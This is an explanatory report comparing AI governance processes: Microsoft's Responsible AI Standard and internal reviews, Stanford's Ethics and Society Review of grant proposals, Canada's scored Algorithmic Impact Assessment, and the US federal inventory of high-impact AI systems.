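Microsoft had concluded that its first version was vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, and more than 30 people worked on the 2022 revision. In its announcement, Microsoft (2022) cited experts who said there was no scientific consensus on how to define emotions, and who doubted that a system could infer them reliably across regions and groups of people. As a result of the revision, the company stopped offering new customers software that estimated age, gender or emotion from a face, and gave existing customers until June 2023 to stop using it.

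The early 2026 revision of the Frontier Governance Framework clarified how Microsoft tracks risks such as loss of control over a model, and disclosed more about its testing. Microsoft says the revision did not change operational policy, but a simple count of revisions gives it the same weight as the one that took emotion recognition off the market.

The latest version of the Standard is a larger rewrite. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page, the company reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws and consulted over 80 employees from more than 30 teams. The new Standard is the first to include a chapter on Microsoft's duties when it deploys other companies' AI applications. Its policy on chatbots that hold long, personal conversations sets limits meant to help users avoid emotional entanglement and adds protections for young people.

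Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the rewrite separates core requirements, which always apply, from requirements for particular scenarios, which the company can revise as risks change. Microsoft plans regular updates, so the yearly count will probably rise, partly because the company can now amend the requirements for one scenario without waiting for the next full version.

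### Reviewing from the inside

Internal reviewers have much better access to a company's systems than an outside board does. Before Microsoft released a voice feature for its Copilot assistant, red teams (people who try to make a system misbehave) tested the underlying model with and without its safeguards. Outside advisers would need the company's permission to do that.

Speed is another advantage. Employees can review ten products a day and advise a team before changes become expensive. They can also draw on specialists. Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers personal medical questions, more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated it, as did members of the public.

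The process's main weakness is its reliance on self-reporting. A product team with a deadline is the first to judge whether its own use is sensitive, and a mistaken or convenient answer could keep the product from reaching the reviewers. Microsoft added quality checks to its generative AI questionnaire during the past year, but the release chapter does not report how many wrong answers they found. Employees can also raise concerns anonymously. Microsoft reports its own results too, in an annual report that fulfils a voluntary promise it made in July 2023, and it chooses which figures and cases to include.

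The reviewers also work for a company that earns money by releasing the products they review. The vice presidents on the council run the divisions that build and sell those products, so they can quickly find engineers to fix a problem, but they also bear the cost of a delay. In 2023 Microsoft dissolved its Ethics and Society team during wider layoffs. That year it also expanded its responsible AI staff from 350 to 400, more than half of them full-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). Microsoft was evidently willing to pay for this work, but it can also close a team whenever it likes.

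The facial recognition cases are the best evidence that Microsoft will sometimes give up a sale. But they involved requests that customers made some years ago, and turning down one police force costs Microsoft much less than holding back a major product of its own.

Outside checks make up for some of this. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and testing, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons. Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An independent body confirmed that the company has a suitable system for managing risks, but did not confirm that the product is safe.

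Researchers outside Microsoft later found a serious flaw in the same assistant, which had been through the company's privacy, security and responsible AI reviews. Attackers could use the assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

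## Stanford's ethics review of research proposals

Stanford University reviews some AI projects at the proposal stage, earlier than Microsoft does. Since 2020, researchers applying for certain grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). A panel questions them about the harm their work could do to society, and they receive no money until the review is complete. According to *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a blog post from PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics, Stanford modelled the review on one at Microsoft's research division.

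### What institutional review boards leave out

American universities already had research ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs). Congress made them a condition of federal health research grants in 1974, after the Tuskegee study. In that study the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis, and for nearly thirty years did not offer the sick men penicillin, the standard treatment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recounts this history in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

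An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, refuse it or require changes. Its members check that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and told them enough to give consent. But under the Common Rule, the regulation that many federal agencies share, an IRB should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

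If a university group had built the benefits office's ranking tool from old case files and removed the applicants' names, the project might not have counted as research on human subjects. If an IRB did review it, the members could ask whether the files were secure, but they would have no mandate to ask what would happen to cash earners once an office started using the tool.

The restriction has a reasonable purpose, since a committee that could weigh effects on policy might block a study because its members disliked the likely conclusions. Some people in the field still want a wider remit. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also try to minimise risks to people who are exposed to a study without being its subjects. This could help a pedestrian near a self-driving car trial,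 but probably not people affected by the finished product years later. The PRIM&R post goes further and suggests that it may be time to revisit the framework itself.

### From the statement to the grant

The review starts with a one-page statement, which Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* required in each application. Researchers describe the risks their project poses to society, who could be affected, and what they will do about those risks. Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives examples of the template's questions, such as whose interests the project excludes and what could go wrong if the model malfunctions in use.

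A panel from several disciplines then reads the statement. Panellists comment on whether the proposed safeguards suit the risks, ask for missing details and add risks that the researchers overlooked. The researchers respond and revise their plans, which can take several rounds.

Stanford HAI illustrates this with an invented project, a tool that helps clinicians make decisions. The researchers recognise that clinicians may rely on it too much, and promise that it will augment clinicians' decisions rather than replace them. The panel might respond that stating this principle isn't enough, and ask how the design puts it into practice. It might also point out that overreliance could especially harm patients with complicated illnesses, who need more of a clinician's attention.

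One project involved an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The template's examples helped the researchers realise that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

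When the panel decides that no feasible safeguard is enough, it discusses with the researchers why it thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and informs the funder. In Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the review's recommendations are one of seven selection criteria, which also include novelty and the team's credentials. A poor review may therefore prevent a grant as well as delay it.

### The risks the panel sees most

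By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for projects worth over $67 million. Microsoft's reviewers handle about 160 generative AI cases in sixteen working days. ESR staff code each proposal and the panel's comments on it by the risks raised.

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias in data or outputs | 80 per cent |
| Deliberate misuse | 61 per cent |
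| Worsening existing inequities | 60 per cent |
| Loss of privacy | 45 per cent |
| Errors or malfunctions of the tool | 34 per cent |
| Leaving affected communities out of the work | 26 per cent |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23 per cent |

An IRB could not have considered many of these risks. One team planned an AI tool to diagnose certain cancers, and the discussion turned to whether insurers might use its results to deny claims, which could leave later patients without cover even if those in the study were safe. Another team wanted to build a language model to help teachers adapt lessons to individual students. The researchers saw that a poorly tuned model could leave struggling students further behind, and they discussed how to avoid putting teachers with little technical experience at a disadvantage.

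The shares show what researchers and panellists thought of, and the template may influence them, since it prompts applicants with common concerns.

### The first-year survey

The ESR's founders published an evaluation of its first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. They analysed the panel's comments, and surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the process. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* reports that 58 per cent of respondents felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

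The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true share, runs from 37 to 77 per cent for influence on design and from 87 to 100 per cent for willingness to return. These intervals are consistent with a small sample of about 26 people, of whom about 15 reported an influence. The review may therefore have influenced most projects or only a large minority.

The researchers' answers suggest that they found the process tolerable, which matters because researchers often complain about the burden of ethics review. But the researchers had some reason to be agreeable, since the people questioning them ran the review and they would have to pass it again for their next HAI grant. "Influenced" could also mean anything from abandoning a dataset to adding a paragraph, and there was no comparison group of similar projects without a review.

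Even a substantial change to a project may not reduce harm. For example, the chemistry team promised to publicise the proper uses of its algorithm, but that would be unlikely to deter someone who wanted to poison people. To find out whether the review prevents harm, someone would have to follow the projects for years and compare them with others that had no such review.

Stanford HAI's 2024 letter gives newer totals but no second survey. It does not state how many proposals the panel sent back or advised against, and it does not describe any check on whether researchers kept their promises after receiving funding.

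### Funding as leverage

A researcher who needs a grant can't bypass the ESR the way Axon bypassed its ethics board when it announced its drones. The requirement also makes researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion take part in one while their project's design is still easy to change.

Several scientific conferences have tried to prompt similar reflection at the end of a project by requiring authors to include a statement on the ethics or broader impact of their papers. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites studies in which researchers often skipped the statement or wrote very little. Those who wrote one often stressed the benefits and avoided the risks. Conferences can also reject papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds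 in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions. But the researchers had already done the work by then, and they could still put the paper online themselves.

Funders have more leverage than conferences, but many have used it mainly to ask about benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that application forms referring to "public benefit" and "societal needs" give applicants little incentive to mention harm. The NSF already asks for a statement of broader impacts, and in its letter Stanford HAI urges the agency to ask about potential harm there as well. It suggests adding one or two reviewers to the existing panels, which may take less time than setting up a separate process.

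The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also tied ethics checks to funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a procedure for every proposal in line for a grant. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious or complex cases could receive a fuller assessment. Unlike Stanford's panelists, these experts were not colleagues of the applicants at the same university.

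This leverage works only on people who want the money. HAI's 2025 seed grants had a budget of $75,000, which a well-funded laboratory could do without, and a company that pays for its own research need not apply. The leverage also weakens once the funder has paid, unless later instalments depend on progress.

The ESR has spread somewhat beyond HAI. Stanford University (2023) stated that other programmes and schools on campus were exploring it and that several major technology companies were using it as a model, but did not name the companies. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had also asked the panel to review projects outside the grant process. Because these requests were voluntary, they are better evidence than the survey that some researchers find the advice useful.

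### How well do institutional review boards work?

IRBs are much older than the ESR and have legal authority, yet nobody has established how well they protect people. GAO found in 2023 that the two federal agencies overseeing them, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), checked whether IRBs followed the regulations but had never assessed whether IRB reviews were effective. Compliance checks can't settle that question, because an IRB could keep complete minutes and still approve a dangerous study.

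Even compliance checks were sparse. About 2,300 IRBs were operating in the United States, but between 2010 and 2021 the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year and OHRP an average of seven. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed to do.

The agencies chose which IRBs to inspect partly by how many studies each one reported reviewing, but GAO found errors in those figures, which OHRP did not verify. At each of 96 organisations with several IRBs, all the IRBs reported the same number. One organisation entered the combined total for its eight boards under each one, overstating its number of studies eightfold.

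The health department's inspector general had called for measures of IRB performance in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. GAO gives several reasons for the lack of progress:

- Researchers have not validated any measure of how well an IRB protects people.
- Sponsors, institutions and research staff also protect participants, so it is hard to isolate what the IRB contributed.
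- There is little funding for studies of the question.

Counting injuries is another possible measure, but the count depends on the kind of research an IRB reviews. An IRB that reviews cancer trials will see far more illness than one that reviews questionnaires, however careful it is. Federal agencies considered a central database of adverse events, meaning any medical problem a participant has during a study, whether or not the study caused it. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would be valid.

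GAO therefore suggested that the agencies consider indirect methods, including peer audits of IRB meetings, surveys of research participants, and mock protocols, which are invented studies with ethical problems for the IRB to find. GAO had already used a similar method in an undercover investigation reported in 2009, when it sent a protocol for a fictitious medical device to three independent IRBs, which have no ties to the institutions running the research. One approved it. GAO also registered a fictitious IRB with OHRP, and officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual.

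Better measures have become more urgent because institutions increasingly rely on IRBs they don't run. Independent boards reviewed 25 per cent of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. Some policymakers worry that boards paid for reviews may favour volume over careful review. The health department agreed with GAO's recommendation to bring experts together on the problem. SACHRP spent much of a March 2023 meeting on it, according to PRIM&R (2023), and has since issued its own recommendation.

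Measuring the ESR's effect on harm would be harder still. An IRB's subjects are known people whom researchers can follow during a study, whereas the ESR considers harms that strangers may suffer years later, after others have turned the research into a product. But Stanford could test how well its panellists spot problems, which the survey of researchers could not show. It could give them mock proposals, or give the same proposal to two separate panels and compare the risks they find.

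## Canada's scored impact assessment for automated decisions

Canada's federal government assesses automated decision systems with a scored questionnaire, whereas Stanford's panellists judge projects by questioning the researchers. A department answers questions about its system, and the total score determines how much outside review the system needs and whether a person has to make the final decision. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can examine individual assessments more closely than they can at Microsoft or Stanford.

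### Which systems need an assessment

Canada's rules come from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how federal departments are managed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. It applies to any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so it covers both simple rule-based software and machine learning.

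The directive covers administrative decisions, which officials make under legal powers and which affect people's rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives the examples of deciding who may enter Canada, who qualifies for a benefit and whether a drug can go on sale. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies even if a system supports only one step and an officer makes the final decision. If the invented benefits office belonged to the federal government, it would have to assess its ranking tool, even though caseworkers decide every claim.

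Many systems need no assessment. The guide leaves out AI that plays no part in administrative decisions, and systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. It also leaves out the Canadian Armed Forces and the Canada Revenue Agency. The 2023 text of the directive excluded agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, but the fourth review proposed including them.

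### How answers become a score

A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into use. It publishes the second version. The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026. An earlier version of the page listed 51 and 34.

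| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Departments have to consider whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, which groups the system would harm most, and how badly it would affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks. The last question should lead the benefits office to consider the applicants at the bottom of its queue.

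Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which handles federal employees' pay, wanted an AI assistant to help its staff clear a backlog of pay cases more than a year old. Its published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives the project three points because it is under intense public scrutiny and three because its clients are particularly vulnerable. The project gets four points because the system's assessments require judgment, but only two for automation, since staff still make the decisions. It gets another two because the department thought mistakes were "likely reversible".

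The sum of the risk points is the raw impact score. The form converts it into a percentage of the maximum, which places the system in one of four levels:

- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

A department gets 15 per cent off its raw score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, and no reduction otherwise.

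The deduction is 15 per cent of the score, not 15 percentage points. It reduced PSPC's raw score of 54 to a current score of 46, whereas subtracting 15 would have left 39. These figures are points, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentage ranges. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a system for handling benefit claims that scored 30 and is at Level I, although 30 per cent would be Level II.

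### What each level requires

The table lists the main duties that vary by level in the 2023 text of the directive. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level, according to the 2026 tool page.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer review** | None | At least one outside expert | At least one outside expert | At least two outside experts |
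| **Notice** | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | The same notice, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| **Explanation** | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation whenever someone is refused a benefit or service or faces regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| **Final decision** | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
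| **Approval to operate** | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where a person can intervene. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results, consulting lawyers and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

Departments can exceed these minimum requirements. PSPC's assistant is at Level II, where a system may decide alone, but the department chose to have its staff check the AI's advice and decide each case.

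### From Level III to Level II

A system with a raw score of 55 per cent is at Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, the system's score drops to 55 × 0.85 = 46.75 per cent, which puts it at Level II.

The department then no longer has to have a person make the final decision, build in points for human intervention, get the deputy head's approval, or publish documentation about the system beyond the basic notice. Staff need only written information about how the system works, not the training courses required at Level III. Under the 2023 text, the department also would not need a plan for keeping the service running if the system failed.

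It still needs at least one expert reviewer and must still tell people that it uses the system and explain each refusal. It must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how the project's effects on people differ by gender, age, ethnicity and other characteristics.

The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is 51 to 58 per cent, from Level IV to Level III if it is 76 to 88 per cent, and from Level II to Level I if it is 26 to 29 per cent. Only the move from Level III to Level II affects whether a person must make the decision.

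The deduction is defensible because a department that has tested its data, kept an audit trail and set up an effective appeal process has reduced the risk, and officers who approve thousands of routine cases may add little. It also gives teams a reason to introduce safeguards early. But the 80 per cent rule makes the benefit very uneven. On the current form, 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points is 61.6, so a department needs 62. A system with 93 risk points, 55 per cent of the maximum, would need a person to decide every case if it had 61 mitigation points, but not if it had 62.

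The deduction also doesn't depend on whether the safeguards address the system's actual risks. A department can earn many of the points through strong privacy protection, which does little for someone who wrongly loses a benefit. Departments also appear to earn some points for things they must all do anyway, such as consulting their lawyers and offering a way to appeal.

### Published peer review

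Peer review is the main outside check on what a department says about its own system. The reviewer can be a university academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation, a specialist from another government body, a paid contractor or a member of an approved advisory board. At Level IV, government reviewers must come from one of three federal bodies with strong technical expertise, such as Statistics Canada. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before it starts using the system.

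Publishing the review makes it more useful than a confidential one, because an applicant's lawyer could read the expert's concerns and ask what the department did about them. However, the department chooses the reviewer, and the 2023 text requires it to publish the findings but not to act on them. Instead of consulting experts, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, whose referees may know little about the service.

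Under the 2023 text, experts were to review the system. The fourth review proposed that they also examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents, which would let them challenge the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, released in January 2025, also recommends including affected groups in the consultations where possible.

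Level I systems need no peer review, so the share of systems that experts have reviewed depends partly on how departments score them. A department could score its most doubtful system at Level I and still truthfully report that every system requiring review had received it.

### How many assessments exist

Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments when Kaye (2024) examined the programme in *AI Governance on the Ground* for the World Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Others covered disability benefits for veterans, air cargo screening, and a police tool that sorts images of child sexual abuse.

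Departments have added more assessments since August 2024. For example, the Open Government Portal lists one on study permit extensions, which the immigration department released in November 2025 and modified in March 2026.

Twenty-two assessments looks low for a national government more than four years after compliance became compulsory, but the count doesn't show how many departments broke the rules. Calculating coverage would require the number of systems that fall under the directive, which excludes those that are too old, still in testing or run by an exempt institution. A low count could mean that departments automate few decisions, have overlooked some of their systems, or have decided that some fell outside the scope.

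The fourth review suggests that the Secretariat did not have reliable confirmation of compliance from every department. The review's first goal was to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that, before a system goes into use, a senior official in the department approve the assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would then publish an annual summary of these reports.

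The 2023 text provides for penalties, which can be any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, the law that governs federal spending and management. Penalties are of little use, though, when an assessment is missing and nobody has noticed.

### The quality of what departments publish

Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials responsible for the tool, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often wrote the early ones, and he thought computer specialists might lack the background to judge effects on people's rights. Assessments improved when lawyers and experts in the service took part. Government departments did not have to consult his team, though he suggested that doing so made assessments more robust.

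PSPC's form shows that a department can write long answers and still get them wrong. It rated the impact on health and well-being as moderate because the assistant would spare its pay staff repetitive work and make their jobs more satisfying. This benefit added two points to the system's risk score. The explanation doesn't mention employees waiting to be paid. The department also rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the tool advises staff on pay. It had some grounds for low ratings, since staff would check the advice and could correct a wrong transaction later, but a late or mistaken payment can matter a great deal to someone with rent due.

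Departments also lack a clear standard to meet. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a House of Commons committee that people trying to apply it had looked for the bar they needed to reach, but "that wasn't developed" (openparliament.ca). In the newer questionnaire, departments report whether a system performs differently for different groups and, if so, whether the difference is justified. They answer yes or no and describe what they have done. Two departments could therefore find the same gap in accuracy and disagree about whether it is justified.

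Earlier reviews by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also found weaknesses. Its *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2022) identified gaps that limited the directive's effectiveness. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* examined peer review and the timing of publication, among other issues. These reviews covered the rules and how departments followed them.

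### The amendments of 2023 and 2025

The government has amended the directive three times since 2019. The April 2021 changes responded to stakeholder feedback. The April 2023 changes widened the directive's scope and added requirements on explanations, bias testing and peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The latest amendments, dated 24 June 2025, followed the fourth review. The government says the amendments make systems more transparent, hold senior officials more clearly accountable and strengthen testing and monitoring. The new questionnaire asks for more detail about systems and their effects, and gives departments more space to explain their answers.

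The government seems to have adopted at least some of the proposals for checking compliance. According to the 2026 tool page, departments must approve their assessments as well as review and update them. The page also cites a reporting duty with the same section number as the proposed compliance summary, which suggests that the government adopted the summary in some form.

Another proposal, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every human override of the system, then use these records to find and fix problems. The records could help show whether oversight works in practice. A rise in overrides for one group of applicants could expose an error that nobody predicted when filling in the form. The current page recommends more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems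 and for those that affect many people, but departments set their own schedules.

### The case for a score

Departments all have to consider the same questions on a common form, including ones they might prefer to avoid. An immigration team cannot leave out reversibility, for example, and a pay team has to consider people with disabilities. Without a score, each department would decide for itself how much review its system needed, and a cautious one might do far more than a careless one with a riskier system. The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, but it does not convert their answers into a score.

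The levels also keep the requirements in proportion to the harm a system could do. A department can introduce a minor system without finding an outside expert or asking the Treasury Board for permission. This leaves reviewers more time for systems that could do lasting damage and gives departments less reason to avoid the process.

The greatest benefit of the assessments may be that they are published. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that they were his main public source of information on the systems that affect his clients. He has criticised the process, but he was surprised when the immigration department published a Gender-based Analysis Plus for a tool that sorts work permit applications. Lawyers had requested such documents before, with little success. This document helped them discover that travel history, country of origin and requests for medical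 examinations affect how the system categorises applicants.

Departments publish their answers, and often the points for each, so an outsider can challenge a specific judgment. Some assessments are also available as data files, and anyone can load saved files into the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* form. If the file and form versions match, a critic could probably load a department's answers, change one and see whether the system moves to a higher impact level.

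### The case against it

As at Microsoft, the people who want a system are the first to judge its risks, and in Canada a high score means more work and delay for them. Kaye notes that tools from the Government of Dubai and a university in Ghana also rely on self-assessment, and that people can misread the scores if documentation and guidance are poor.

The instructions make this problem worse. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a team that has never investigated a danger gets a lower risk score than one that investigated and found it. Some questions about training data now include "unsure" as an answer and ask for an explanation, which at least records what the department doesn't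 know.

The total also looks more exact than it is. Officials decided how many points each question deserved, and their choices could reasonably have been different. The data section carries slightly more weight than the impact section. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent, which is Level II, so it could make decisions without human involvement. No real system is likely to have this profile, but low scores elsewhere can offset a severe effect on people. The published ranges leave small gaps between levels. A system with 86 risk points scores 50.9 per cent, which falls between Level II and Level III, so its level depends on how the software rounds.

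A score near a threshold gives a department a strong reason to reconsider its answers. Before the 2025 update, the online form took at least 35 minutes, teams could repeat it as often as they liked, and the government did not store their attempts. This let a team check whether a safer design would lower its score. A team could also keep the design, change "moderate impact" to "little to no impact" and publish only the last attempt. American agencies have a similar incentive when they decide which of their systems count as high-impact.

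Senior approval and publication should discourage the most obvious manipulation, but a change of one or two points could easily look like an honest difference of opinion. Researchers could test for manipulation this small by checking whether published scores cluster just below the thresholds and mitigation scores just above 80 per cent, though a few dozen assessments may be too few for a clear answer. They would learn more by comparing each department's design-stage answers with its final ones, especially where the score fell but the system stayed the same.

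## The US government's list of high-impact AI systems

Canada scores each system with a questionnaire, whereas US federal agencies mainly have to decide whether a system's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. If it does, the system is "high-impact", and the agency must put a set of safeguards in place or stop using it. Each agency classifies its own systems, and several changed their classifications around the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026.

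### What the memorandum requires

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21, replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. M-25-21 applies to executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to national security systems, and it creates no rights for the public.

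Every agency must have a chief AI officer. About two dozen major agencies must also convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board includes officials responsible for areas such as cybersecurity, budget, privacy and civil rights, and can consult outside experts. It coordinates policy and does not have to approve each system. Agencies must let trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a particular use of AI.

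Agencies must also update an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and publish it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* tells them to list uses that are in development, on trial, deployed or recently retired, whether they built the software or bought it. They can report collectively on routine uses, such as drafting documents or summarising reports, unless a use is high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

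The definition of high-impact covers effects on civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to jobs, credit, housing and government services. An AI use can meet the definition even if a person oversees the decision. M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. These include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can reverse that determination at any time.

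The ranking tool in the hypothetical benefits office nearly fits one of these categories, which includes decisions on applications for benefits. The office could argue that the ranking is not a principal basis for any decision because caseworkers decide every claim, but that argument would fail under Canada's directive.

An agency with a high-impact system must:

- test it before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
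- complete an impact assessment and keep it up to date
- monitor it for harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- arrange suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment must include an independent review. The reviewer works for the agency but can't have helped develop the system, and records any gaps or concerns. The official who decides whether to accept the risk must receive these comments but can still accept it. Canada's peer reviewers come from outside the department.

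### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

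Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. M-25-21 does not set a maximum size or length, so a pilot could affect many people before it clearly lost the exemption.

Agencies had 365 days to document that their high-impact systems complied, and had to safely discontinue any that did not. An agency whose system did not yet comply could finish the required safeguards, obtain a waiver, return the system to development, retire it, or decide that it was not high-impact. Any of these would take the system off a list of violations, but if a high-impact system stayed in use, only finishing the safeguards would give the people it affected all of them.

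### What the 2025 inventory contains

Agencies reported 3,611 individual AI uses for 2025 and designated 445 of them, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 215 of these. The counts in GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) match those in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register rebuilt from OMB's official file. According to the register, agencies classified another 110 uses as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", so searching the file for "high-impact" gives an incorrect count of 555.

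The growth rate is less certain. GovExec reports a rise of 105 per cent, from 1,757 uses in 2024. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, reports a rise of 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The two sources also give different counts of the agencies that reported, 56 and 41. Brookings attributes some of the increase to clearer reporting instructions.

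Agencies differ greatly in how much of their AI they consider high-impact.

| Department or agency | All reported uses | High-impact uses | High-impact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59 per cent |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36 per cent |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23 per cent |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9 per cent |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4 per cent |
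| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2 per cent |

These agencies do different work, which must explain part of the variation. VA treats patients, for example, while many of NASA's uses are probably scientific. But Health and Human Services reported 89 uses that support health and medical services, and only two high-impact uses of any kind. Some of the variation may therefore come from how strictly each agency reads "principal basis".

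The inventory contains much less about safeguards. For each safeguard, about 71 per cent of the 445 high-impact entries have no answer. This figure overstates agencies' failure to report, because they had to answer only for deployed systems, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. They may also have put safeguards in place without reporting them. Agencies answered the question about appeals for 128 systems. They had an established process for 16, were still working on one for 78, and considered the question inapplicable to 34.

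Brookings counted only deployed high-impact uses, the more appropriate denominator, and still found that more than 85 per cent lacked at least some of the required information.

### What agencies did at the deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. Several agencies had recently posted new versions of their inventories, which can be compared with what their spokespeople said.

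| Agency | Updated inventory | Agency's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment | It had complied |
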